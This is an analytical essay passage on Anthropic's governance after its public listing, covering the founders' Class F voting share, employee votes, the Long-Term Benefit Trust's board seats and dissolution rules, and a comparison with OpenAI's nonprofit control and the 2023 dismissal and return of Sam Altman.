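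The trust's Class T stock lets it elect most of the directors but gives it no other general voting rights. Anthropic has also planned for this stock disappearing or passing to someone with no commitment to the mission. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* says directors would then still have to follow the charter's "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose". This is a weak fallback because those provisions leave the board so much discretion.

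Class E gives staff votes, and Mowshowitz found that each employee's allotment depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Someone who has pledged most of her shares gains less from a rise in the price, so the formula favours staff with less of their own money at stake in commercial decisions. It may also favour staff who think like the founders, who have made large pledges themselves. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the class as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. The class probably matters most when staff vote with the founders, since the two groups can together overrule the trust.

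### The founders' single share

The single Class F share carries 50.1% of the total votes, however many other votes there are. If the Class A shares have *V* votes between them, the Class F share has (0.501 ÷ 0.499) × *V*, or about 1.004*V*. With 7.5 billion Class A shares, that is a little over 7.5 billion votes. If Anthropic issued another billion Class A shares to pay for data centres, the Class F share would gain about a billion votes and the founders would keep their majority.

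The Founder LLC decides how to vote this share by majority, with one vote for each continuing founder. Any four of the seven can therefore direct 50.1% of the general vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. The other three could vote their own Class A shares the opposite way, but those come to less than 5% of the general vote.

The members are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela (Anthropic's president and board chair), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann is not a member, as Protos noted, and has no part in the 50.1%. He has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, and the prospectus acknowledges that he is "often referred to as a co-founder".

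The founders acquired this majority only by taking the company public, after which outside investors could no longer win a general vote. Anthropic's filing provided for the Class F share to be created immediately before the offering closed. Until then, the founders' own stock made up about a quarter of Class A, so other investors could in principle have outvoted them. In September, Business Standard, citing the news site The Information, reported that Anthropic was asking those investors to approve the change.

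The trust already elects most of the board, so it isn't obvious what the founders' majority adds. An investor who bought every Class A share would still face a board mostly chosen by the trust, and under Delaware law a merger generally needs the board's approval before shareholders vote on it. The Class F share stops outside shareholders from electing the remaining directors or passing proposals, which is an ordinary way to insulate a company from its investors. It also stops them from rejecting a merger that the board and the founders want, even though the founders may have interests of their own in the deal. Finally, it gives the founders power to oppose the trust that they would lack if ordinary investors held those votes.

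### When the founders' votes end

The Class F share expires after a specified event rather than on a fixed date. Business Standard reported in September that the arrangement lasts as long as three of the seven founders keep a minimum number of shares. That report relied on people familiar with the planning and came before the public filing, but KSL's later description of the filing broadly agrees, saying the share disappears once most of the founders are no longer involved.

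Until then, each departure leaves fewer people in charge of the same 50.1%. If the LLC continues to decide by simple majority, five remaining founders would need three votes, and three would need only two. If both Amodeis were among the last three, the brother and sister could direct the general vote together. Departures could also remove opposition within the LLC. If three founders resigned in protest over safety and lost their LLC votes by leaving the company, the four they opposed would have sole control of the LLC.

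Anthropic's public shareholders get no vote on extending the founders' control, unlike those in Bebchuk and Kastiel's proposal. The founders can prolong it by staying and keeping enough shares, whatever investors think of their performance. Mowshowitz expects the share to expire well after the date when Anthropic expects the "singularity", the point at which AI advances too fast for people to follow. If he is right, the founders will hold the decisive general vote throughout the period when it matters most.

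When the Class F share ends, Class E will end with it, and Class A will have the whole general vote. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, so only about a third of the directors will face election in any year. Companies once commonly used these staggered boards to resist hostile takeovers, because a bidder who wins one annual election has to wait for the next to get a majority. Most large American companies have since moved to electing every director annually, according to KSL.

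A bidder would find it even harder to take over Anthropic. The board had seven seats in September, according to Business Standard, so the trust's majority would be at least four directors. If the other three seats were spread evenly across the groups, public shareholders would elect about one director a year and would have chosen only a minority of the board after three years. This largely answers the objection that a sunset gives the market control of a mission-driven lab. Most of the founders' control over the company's direction would pass to the trust, so the value of the sunset depends on how well the trust does its job.

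### Votes compared with ownership

The founders own 9%, 13% or 22% of Anthropic, depending on the total used. The individual holdings that Financial Express took from the prospectus add up to about 1.68 billion shares after the offering, including some options and restricted stock units, which are promises of shares. These holdings were worth about $163 billion at the first day's closing price.

The figure of 22% comes from adding the founders' seven holdings of 3.2%, but those are percentages of Class A, which excludes more than two-fifths of the company's shares. The founders own 12.7% of all 13.22 billion shares outstanding, which is the best measure of their present economic stake. They own 9.3% of the fully diluted count of 18.14 billion, which includes shares that Anthropic has promised to staff and others. Their stake will fall to roughly that level if Anthropic delivers every promised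 share.

The founders also vote their own Class A shares, so their total is higher than the 50.1% that most reports mention. Class A has 49.9% of the general vote, and the founders' 22.4% of Class A gives them another 11.2%. Together with the 50.1% from Class F, they have 61.3% of the general vote when they all vote the same way.

The next table shows that total as the founders reduce their holdings, assuming nothing else changes and enough of them keep the minimum required for the Class F share. The last column shows what the total would be if Anthropic had instead given the founders conventional shares with ten votes each, which became ordinary shares when transferred.

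| Founders' position | Stake in all outstanding shares | Votes with the Class F share | Votes with ten-vote shares instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the offering | 12.7% | 61.3% | 74% |
| After selling half their shares | 6.3% | 55.7% | 56% |
| After parting with 80% | 2.5% | 52.3% | 32% |

Selling half their shares would halve the founders' financial stake in the company but reduce their share of the vote by less than six percentage points. Ten-vote shares would give the founders more votes at first, but they would lose their majority after parting with about 60% of their holdings. Each has pledged to give away 80%, so they would eventually lose it. The Class F share lets them fulfill the pledge and keep the majority if the minimum holding is low enough.

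A founder can donate shares and still vote them. Dario Amodei's total includes 4.6 million shares held by donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends gifts to charities. Irrevocable proxies let him vote those shares, according to Financial Express. These shares are few compared with his 237 million others, but if the founders used the same method for their main donations, their votes would fall by less than the table shows.

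Founders who have pledged to give their money away may be less tempted to put personal wealth before safety. But a higher share price would also give them more to donate, so they could persuade themselves that growth serves the causes they want to fund.

### Control by seven people or by one

Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares that carry ten votes each, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Considers Super-Voting Shares for Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, also concentrated power in him when it recently went public. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei has one of the seven votes in the Founder LLC, so he needs three colleagues to agree with him.

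This is a real limit because one founder's illness, bad judgment or private quarrel cannot determine the Class F vote, and a chief executive who must persuade three others has to give reasons. Meta's experience suggests the value of having someone in a position to object. In August it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholder activists who had raised the subject at annual meetings but could not outvote Zuckerberg. In the Founder LLC, four worried members could outvote their chief executive.

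Whether they would do so is less certain. The Straits Times notes that the seven have stayed united in the five years since they founded the company, and that some have known each other for more than a decade. That unity lowers the risk of a reckless split but also makes dissent less likely. The members have nearly equal holdings and all work for Anthropic, where five of them serve under the other two, the chief executive and the president. They may well share blind spots about Anthropic's products, its rivals or its own trustworthiness. Seven votes therefore protect better against one person's failings than against a mistake the whole group makes, and no outsider has a vote in the LLC.

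### Whether the founders are "distinctly equipped"

Anthropic says it gives the founders this power because they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Some evidence supports this. All seven previously worked at OpenAI and left to build a lab according to their own view of safety. TIME reported that Dario Amodei wrote most of OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to developing powerful AI safely. These facts show a long and probably sincere interest in the mission. They are much weaker evidence of how the founders would choose if safety threatened Anthropic's lead, and OpenAI's crisis in 2023 showed that nobody can tell from a carefully written commitment who will prevail in a dispute.

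The terms of the Class F share partly fit this reason. If control depends on the particular qualities of seven people, it should end when they go, and under these terms it does. A founder with ten-vote shares, by contrast, may be able to leave control to an heir. But the terms include no test of whether the founders are still good stewards.

Anthropic warned investors that its structure could obstruct a merger or tender offer that the company does not want, and that the interests of the trust, the Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other shareholders, UA.News reported. CNA's *Explainer-What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* also warns that the board may not resolve conflicts between investors and the mission in investors' favour.

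Lawyers list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so these warnings are poor evidence that any conflict already exists. A defender of the structure would also say that the takeover warning describes what the structure is meant to do, which is to stop a bidder who would profit by cutting safety. But the same votes would also help defeat a bidder who planned to test models more carefully than the founders do.

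The warning about individual founders' interests is harder to defend as part of the design. A founder might prefer a merger that secures him a senior job, or oppose one that would end his influence, for reasons unrelated to the mission. According to Protos, Anthropic told buyers that they could not change the outcome "regardless of how they vote", so investors who bought at $83 have little reason to complain that the company misled them about this. But the founders are also supposed to be stewards for people outside the company, who never agreed to this arrangement.

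Anthropic also claims in its filing that its culture makes AI capability and safety "mutually reinforcing". The argument for the Class F share depends on cases where they are not. Anthropic concedes that such cases may arise, warning that its structure could produce decisions "that may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests".

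## Directors elected by Anthropic's trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to hold both its managers and its investors to its mission. The trustees own no stock themselves, but the trust's Class T share lets them elect most of the directors, who choose the chief executive. This power restrains managers only if the trustees can fill those seats freely and nobody can easily overrule them. The terms of the listing weakened the trustees' control over one seat and gave the founders a larger role in any attempt to overrule the trust.

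### The design of 2023

Anthropic's first investment documents, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic revised the legal design and looked for members. In 2023 it amended its charter to create the Class T stock, which it gave to the trust.

Anthropic justifies the trust by arguing that customers, staff and suppliers can bargain over the harm a powerful AI system might do them. The general public cannot, because it has no contract with the company. Anthropic also argues that directors' incentives favour profit even in a public benefit corporation, because directors answer only to stockholders. The trust gives some of the stockholders' powers over directors to people with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic wanted the trustees to ensure, for example, that its leaders had reason to check future models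 for catastrophic risks instead of racing to release them first. It didn't expect the trustees to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions.

Most trusts hold property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, whose trustees serve an aim instead. Anthropic's outside lawyers explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust's aim mirrors the company's. Trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects. Like the directors, they must therefore seek a balance, and they are not obliged to put safety first.

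The trust was to elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, and finally three. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, obtained the charter from the state of Delaware and described it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024). The trust would gain the third director on 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board found that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever was earlier. Anthropic reasoned that a young company works best with few parties to consult, and that checks matter more as its effects on the world increase. The delay also gave it time to correct the trust's design, which was experimental.

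Class T stock also entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain major actions. Under the charter that Stein-Perlman read, Anthropic had to give them five days' notice before selling or transferring stock that carried half or more of the votes. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reports that by October 2026 the list included transferring a sufficiently capable AI model. The trustees cannot veto these actions. To stop one, they have to persuade the directors or replace them, and five days is a short time to do either.

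Trustees serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, though they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. According to Anthropic, trustees hold no equity or share in the profits and are paid only for their time and service. The lawyers present the short terms as a way to make trustees re-evaluate one another often. Short terms also make it easy for trustees to drop a colleague who has become awkward, by not re-electing them.

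### The trustees and the directors they chose

Neil Buddy Shah, who comes from global health and chairs the trust, is the only one of the first five trustees who remains. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, left in April 2024 to work for the US government's AI Safety Institute. Both places were still empty at the end of May 2024, as Stein-Perlman noted in comments on his post that month, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, who ran charitable organisations, have also left.

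The trustees have since chosen three new colleagues:

- Richard Fontaine, appointed in June 2025, has worked at the National Security Council and the State Department.
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, appointed in January 2026, is a legal scholar who helped lead California's working group on advanced AI models.
- Ben Bernanke, the most recent of the three, chaired the Federal Reserve and won a Nobel prize in economics.

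When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it named four trustees, one fewer than the design requires. A later comment under Stein-Perlman's post listed three, leaving out Cuéllar. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) described a five-member trust in November, but that number may include vacant seats.

The trustees have elected four directors.

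| Director | Background | Appointed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Co-founder of the software company Confluent | May 2024 | Resigned in May 2026 |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | Lead independent director |
| Chris Liddell | Former White House official under Trump | February 2026 | Member of the safety and risk committee |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | April 2026 | Member of the safety and risk committee |

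Liddell's inclusion in this table is an inference, because Anthropic did not say who appointed him. When Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment on 14 April, it said directors appointed by the trust were now a majority. A majority of the seven-member board is at least four, and the table lists only three besides Liddell. One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post thought the fourth might be Daniela Amodei, whose seat he believed had passed to the trust in 2024 without the trustees replacing her. But by October she held one of the seats that ordinary shareholders fill, which leaves Liddell.

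The trust was slow to use its power. A press report that Stein-Perlman quoted in May 2024 said the trust would be able to elect three of the five directors from that November. Its appointees became a majority about 17 months after that November and remained one for 38 days, until Kreps resigned on 22 May 2026. His seat was still vacant on 7 October, according to loops. An empty seat does nothing to protect the mission, and the trustees didn't need investors' permission to fill it, although good directors are hard to find and the board's growth to seven seats raised the number the trust needed for a majority.

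### Seven seats before and after the listing

Press accounts of the new board seem to conflict. Stokel-Walker reported that the trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a partly automated rewrite of Associated Press reporting, said the trust elects three directors directly and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

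Both accounts are right if one of the trust's four seats has an extra condition. Two people who have studied Anthropic's structure describe such a condition. Jesse Fried said in The Irish Times that a founder-controlled committee could help overrule one of the trust's four appointments, and Mowshowitz found one of the four seats "trickier" than the rest. The trust therefore fills three seats freely and needs the committee's agreement to fill the fourth.

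| Who fills the seat | Early October 2026 | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| The trust alone | 4, one of them vacant | 3 |
| The trust, with the nominating committee's consent | 0 | 1 |
| Common shareholders | 2 | 0 |
| Holders of voting preferred stock | 1 | 0 |
| All voting shareholders, with the founders in the majority | 0 | 3 |

Before the listing, investors with preferred stock elected one director, Yasmin Razavi. Anthropic had created a seat for investors in 2023 so that the board would always hear their views directly. Now the founders, who hold a majority of the general vote, choose all three directors outside the trust's control. The founders also gained a say over the trust's fourth seat, so in effect each side names three directors and the two must agree on the seventh.

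Because of the trust's power over the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company and does not require it to have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story carried by The Standard. The committee limits the trust's power over the board.

The trust was supposed to have a board majority that did not depend on management's agreement, and it now lacks one. There are respectable reasons for wanting the trustees and management to agree on the seventh director. If the trustees could name four directors alone, a few people with no stake in the company could take it over, the danger that Fried and Reiter saw in Ben & Jerry's. The founders cannot take over the board alone either.

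### The votes needed to dismiss the chief executive

The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit noted, because they can only elect and remove directors. If all seven directors vote and a simple majority decides, dismissal takes four votes. Three can come from the directors in the trust's three free seats, since the trustees can replace any who refuse. The fourth must come from the agreed director or one of the three directors the founders elect.

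If the agreed director supports the chief executive, the trustees cannot remove that director on their own, because removal also requires the committee's consent. If the director supports dismissal, the trustees can refuse to remove them, even if the founders now regret accepting the appointment. Much would therefore depend on a choice made long before the dispute, when neither side knew what it would be about.

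A vacancy in that seat generally helps management. With six directors, a vote could split three to three, and the motion would fail for lack of a majority. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. If the new charter keeps that rule, the nominating committee could give him the decisive vote on most contested questions by withholding its consent to new candidates. He would have an obvious conflict of interest in a vote on his own dismissal, however, and if he had to leave the meeting, three of the remaining five directors could remove him.

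In *Harvard Law*, an article about Fried and Reiter's work, Gioino (2026) reported in June that certain decisions needed more than a simple majority of Anthropic's board. If dismissing the chief executive is one of them, the trustees would need the vote of at least one director elected by the founders.

After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it could not, TIME reported. His answer reassured people who feared losing a chief executive overnight, but would worry anyone who hoped the trust could remove one. For 38 days in 2026, the trust had four directors, who could have dismissed Amodei by a simple majority without anyone else's vote. After the listing, the trustees could get that fourth vote only through a founder-controlled committee.

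### How the trust can be changed or dissolved

The 2023 design allowed three ways of changing the trust. The trustees could agree a change with the stockholders. Until they gained the power to elect a majority of the board, they could also agree one with the directors. Finally, a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees, and the required supermajority was to rise with the trust's power. Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe", reasoning that nobody gets such a novel arrangement right at the first attempt.

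As Stein-Perlman read the charter in 2024, an amendment affecting the trust needed approval from at least 75% of the board as well as from the stockholders. On a five-member board, that means four directors, so once the trust had elected three, at least two of them would have had to agree. On a seven-member board, it means six directors, including at least three of the four elected by the trust.

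loops found no clause in the charter of autumn 2026 that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting its Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's own consent along with a supermajority of several classes. Any way of removing the trust against its will therefore had to be in the separate trust agreement, which was not public on 7 October. Nor was a voting agreement that the trust seems to have joined, which could in principle bind the trustees' choice of directors. loops expected that the listing might bring both documents out, but press accounts since then have relied mainly on the prospectus.

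The rule after the listing is harder to establish. The Financial Times reported an 85% threshold. HeadTopics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), a copy of an NPR report, reported that dissolving the trust requires approval from all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. Mowshowitz read the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Roberto Tallarita similarly warned NPR that the founders and employees could ally and "neutralize" the trustees' rights in a fight over whether a model was safe.

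NPR's rule and Mowshowitz's reading are consistent only under certain assumptions about whose votes count. The founders have 61.3% of the general vote, including the Class F share. If that share counted toward the majority, seven founders voting together could dissolve the trust without any employee's support. Mowshowitz and Tallarita both think the employees matter, which suggests either that the Class F share doesn't count or that changing the trust is one of the limited matters on which employees can vote their Class E stock. Neither gives the weight of the Class E votes, so it is impossible to say how many employees the founders would need.

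Even if only Class A stock counted, the founders and employees together might hold close to a majority. The founders own 22.4% of the class, so they would need a little over a third of the rest for a majority. NPR reported that employees' combined equity was worth $232 billion, which is about 2.4 billion shares at the first day's closing price. If all of those shares were voting Class A stock and none belonged to the founders, the two groups would together have just over half of the class. Their actual share is probably lower, since the $232 billion may include founders' shares or awards that Anthropic has not yet delivered.

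An 85% threshold would protect the trust much better. If it applied to the general vote, the founders would need about three-fifths of the votes they do not hold. The threshold resembles the rising supermajority in the 2023 design and could be an older rule, or a rule for amending the trust without dissolving it. The NPR account is more specific and came after the listing, so it is the better guide to how the trust can be dissolved, though only the text of the agreement could confirm this.

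On each of these readings, outside investors cannot remove the trust unless the founders agree. This is a large change from the arrangement that Fried and Reiter thought better than OpenAI's, in which a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust and remove its directors. Gioino called this power a "kill switch", and Fried expected trustees to back down if investors strongly disliked their plans. After the listing, the founders, who include the two most senior managers, have the most influence over whether it is used. The threat to trustees therefore comes less from the market than it did before, and more from the people they are supposed to supervise.

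This is partly offset by a rule that, according to NPR, all seven founders must agree to dissolve the trust. Four founders can direct the Class F vote, but a single founder who thought the trustees were right could block the other six from dissolving it. The protection will last only as long as such a founder stays in the group, unless founders who leave Anthropic keep their veto.

### Whether the trust is powerless

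Stein-Perlman argued in 2024 that the published facts were consistent with a trust that would lose its powers as soon as it displeased the stockholders. Even if the stockholders never acted, the threat could be enough to make the trustees comply. He also took Anthropic's secrecy as a sign that the terms were weak and would look bad, since otherwise publishing the agreement, or just the percentages in it, would do the company little harm.

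Israel partly answered the worry about investors in the press report that Stein-Perlman quoted, saying that Amazon and Google held no voting shares and so would not count toward a supermajority to rewrite the trust's rules. The charter also reassured Stein-Perlman somewhat. He thought the 75% rule would give the trust a good deal of protection once it had elected three directors, and he later tentatively judged the stockholders' threshold reasonable. But he still believed the most important terms were in the agreement he could not see.

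The argument from secrecy is suggestive at best, since companies keep many agreements private out of habit or because the other parties want them to. But Anthropic has repeatedly cited the trust as a reason to believe the company will put safety before profit, and the public cannot check that claim without seeing the terms on which others can change the trust.

Fried takes a milder view of the listing's effects, telling The Irish Times that the changes had "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally altering Anthropic's governance. That is fair if Anthropic is compared with an ordinary company, whose shareholders elect every director. But the loss of one freely chosen director matters more than he allows if the test is whether the trust can dismiss a chief executive over the founders' opposition, because that director was the fourth vote.

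A trust can also be weak because its trustees know too little. Anthropic's trustees have a right to request any information or resources they reasonably need, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The company may refuse, for example to protect confidential customer information or where the expense or effort would be clearly unreasonable. In its responsible scaling policy, which sets rules for matching safeguards to what its models can do, Anthropic also promised to give the trustees safety test results promptly, as Stein-Perlman's post records. Each quarter, the employee in charge of the policy would send them a report noting any failures to carry it out.

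These rights are better than most shareholders get, but the company's own staff carry out the tests and write the reports. OpenAI's directors worked more closely with Altman than a trustee works with Amodei, yet when they dismissed him in 2023, they complained that he had not been consistently candid with them. The right to request information helps little if trustees don't know there is something to ask about. Because the right also covers resources, the trustees might be able to have Anthropic pay for outside experts, which would help if they did so regularly.

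Few of the trustees could judge a technical dispute themselves. Stein-Perlman regarded Matheny and Christiano as the trust's two AI safety experts, and worried in 2024 that it had not replaced them with similar people. It still has not done so, and the current trustees know about health, national security, law and economics. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026.

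When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic replied in effect that this breadth is deliberate, because advanced AI will affect the economy and public institutions as well as computer systems. Cuéllar has worked on rules for advanced AI, and Bernanke endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of human extinction from AI. Trustees also choose directors rather than inspect models, and a well-informed layman can recognise a competent director. But the two members of the board's safety and risk committee whom The Standard named, Narasimhan and Liddell, are not AI safety specialists either. Narasimhan has relevant experience of testing products before release, having overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines, but regulators make the final decision on drugs, and no regulator does so for most AI models.

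Few people outside Anthropic can hold the trustees to account. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue its trustees, so Delaware law allows the trust's documents to specify who may enforce it. Anthropic's lawyers named the company and groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. A member of the public who thought the trustees were neglecting safety could not sue them under these provisions, whereas state attorneys general have authority over the OpenAI Foundation. Stein-Perlman at first feared that stockholders could use the enforcement clause to control the trust. An independent person told him that the clause was a normal feature of Delaware law and mattered only if the trustees broke their own rules, but he had not verified this.

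The trustees choose new members themselves, which makes the lack of outside scrutiny more serious. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or could raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Four of those five trustees have now left, so the founders' direct influence has faded. But the trustees must still consult the founders, among others, about new members, and a candidate whom Anthropic's leaders strongly disliked would presumably need determined supporters. Anthropic's lawyers describe the consultation as a way to keep a close working relationship. But the trustees' most important duty might be to dismiss the chief executive, which is a reason for them to keep more distance from him.

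### What the trustees are known to have done

Almost all of the trustees' documented actions are appointments of directors and new trustees. Anthropic says the trustees also advise its board and leaders on critical decisions, especially those about AI's risks and effects on society. Bernanke is to advise on the company's economic research as well. Such advice could be valuable, but a trustee who helps with the company's work may find it harder to judge that work as an outsider.

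Less is known about what the trustees do in private. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that the alignment between the trust and the founders had helped them delay the general release of Claude Mythos, a model with dangerous hacking abilities, when they felt they were ahead of their rivals. His interpretation, as an outsider, doesn't show that the trustees asked for the delay or that Anthropic would have acted differently without them. Other claims are weaker still. One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post suspected that Anthropic had announced Kreps's election in 2024 in response to the criticism there, but guessed that the appointment was already in progress. Another thought the timing was a coincidence or the result of questions inside the company.

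It is also unclear how much influence the trustees have over safety decisions through their choice of directors. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. If managers can make that decision alone, the trustees may learn of it only afterwards, when their main remedy is to replace the directors who allowed it.

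Fried told Gioino in June that Anthropic's arrangement had not yet been tested, and the trustees and founders have not clashed publicly since. Outsiders can infer little about the trust's influence from the lack of open conflict. The directors of Ben & Jerry's settled their disputes with Unilever in private for two decades, and Anthropic's trustees may also have changed decisions privately, or they may never have tried.

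## Nonprofit control of OpenAI

OpenAI's nonprofit board has openly used the kind of power that Anthropic's trustees, as far as outsiders know, have not used. In November 2023 it fired Altman, and four days later it agreed to take him back. The nonprofit still controls OpenAI, under terms it settled with two state governments in 2025.

### The capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit lab with no shareholders. By 2019 it needed more money than a nonprofit could raise, so it created a for-profit subsidiary in which investors and staff could hold stakes with limited returns. Microsoft first invested $1 billion, and OpenAI promised it a portion of future profits up to 100 times that amount, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*. Profits above the caps would go to the nonprofit's mission, as Outlook Business'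 *OpenAI Wants To Go Public, But AI Economics May Face A Reality* explains. An ordinarily successful company would not reach a $100 billion ceiling on a $1 billion investment. OpenAI presented the caps as a safeguard so that if artificial general intelligence (AGI) produced extraordinary profits, they would benefit humanity.

The nonprofit's board governed the subsidiary, and investors received no control. Microsoft had no seat on the board even after investing more than $13 billion. The nonprofit's power did not depend on how much of the subsidiary it owned. Its stake in 2023 was reportedly about 2%, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), a critique by lawyers, AI safety advocates and a former OpenAI employee.

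No shareholder or member could vote the nonprofit's directors out. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say over Sam Altman* reported that bylaws from January 2016 let a majority of the directors add or remove other directors. The board had six directors in November 2023. Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for OpenAI, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner did not. A majority was four, so as long as Altman and Brockman supported each other, the other directors could remove either of them only if all four agreed.

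Microsoft influenced OpenAI's research even without a vote. 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine article based on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, reports that Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, doubted the 2019 investment. OpenAI's game-playing systems and robotic hand had not impressed him, and he wanted an assistant that could read books and answer questions about them. OpenAI's researchers decided to train a larger language model, partly to win him over. After the deal, some staff around Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, thought it gave Microsoft more access to OpenAI's technology than Altman had told them.

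### The dismissal and return of Altman

On 17 November 2023 Sutskever told Altman on a video call that the board had dismissed him. The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, but gave no example. It had met without telling Brockman, its chair, and removed him as a director too. He promptly resigned from the company, Fortune (2023) reported. OpenAI's investors also had no warning, according to another Fortune (2023) article. Fortune (2023) also reported that the company then told staff the cause was a "breakdown in communications", not malfeasance or anything related to its safety, financial or security practices.

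The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. She pushed to rehire Altman and Brockman, and the board soon replaced her. Microsoft offered to employ both men and any staff who followed them. By Monday 20 November hundreds of employees had signed a letter asking the directors to resign. Murati signed first, although she had told the board about problems with Altman's management. Sutskever also signed.

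The next day the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Of the four directors who had acted against him, only D'Angelo stayed. The new directors included Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, according to *Non-profit motives*, an article from The Economist. Altman regained his seat on the board in March 2024, after the outside review attributed his dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety.

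Later testimony makes that distinction less clear. In May 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, jurors watched a recording of a former director who had voted for the dismissal. The director was concerned that Altman's pattern of deception had fostered a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*). Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, and that he was not telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Directors depend on the chief executive for much of what they know about safety, so if they cannot trust him, they cannot supervise it properly, even if no particular model worries them.

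### Why the legal right was not enough

Investors had no vote that could reverse the board's decision, but staff had a strong financial reason to want Altman back. OpenAI was preparing a tender offer that would let employees sell shares at roughly three times the company's previous valuation. Buyers were unlikely to pay that price for a lab in turmoil, and the shares might have become worthless if the company collapsed.

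Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to resign much less risky. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to use its technology, so staff could have continued much of the same work there. Each signature also made staying less attractive, because anyone who stayed might own shares in a lab that had lost most of its researchers. Even an employee who distrusted Altman therefore had a reason to sign. This may explain why Murati and Sutskever signed, though they may simply have wanted to keep the lab together.

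If the directors had insisted on the dismissal, they would have controlled a company with few staff, while Microsoft, its main investor and supplier, employed the people who had left. Much of the work would have moved with them to an ordinary listed company with no nonprofit above it. A director who cared only about OpenAI's mission could reasonably have decided that reinstating Altman did less damage. The board had a legal right to choose the chief executive, but it had no comparable control over the staff and computers that made the position valuable.

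### Whether to blame the directors or the structure

Many observers blamed the directors. A witness at the Musk trial said the board had followed bad legal advice, but experts quoted in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) thought poor governance was a more likely cause. The law firm Foley & Lardner noted that Delaware holds nonprofit directors to largely the same standards as company directors, including a duty to inform themselves before deciding. The four directors knew a lot about Altman, but they seem to have known much less about how staff would react. The board asked employees to accept the loss of a popular leader without giving any examples to support its accusation. A better-prepared board might have published some of its evidence, found a permanent successor and secured Murati's public support first.

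Others blamed the structure. *Non-profit motives* judged that an arrangement designed to resist investors seeking quick profits "now seems unworkable". Better preparation would not have changed the value of staff shares or Microsoft's ability to hire. A fuller explanation might have won over some employees, but they would still have lost money by supporting the board.

Both explanations are probably partly right, and one episode cannot separate them. The episode suggests that to remove a chief executive, a board needs allies among the people who could leave, as well as the legal right. It is much weaker evidence that no nonprofit board could ever remove a chief executive, because these directors made mistakes.

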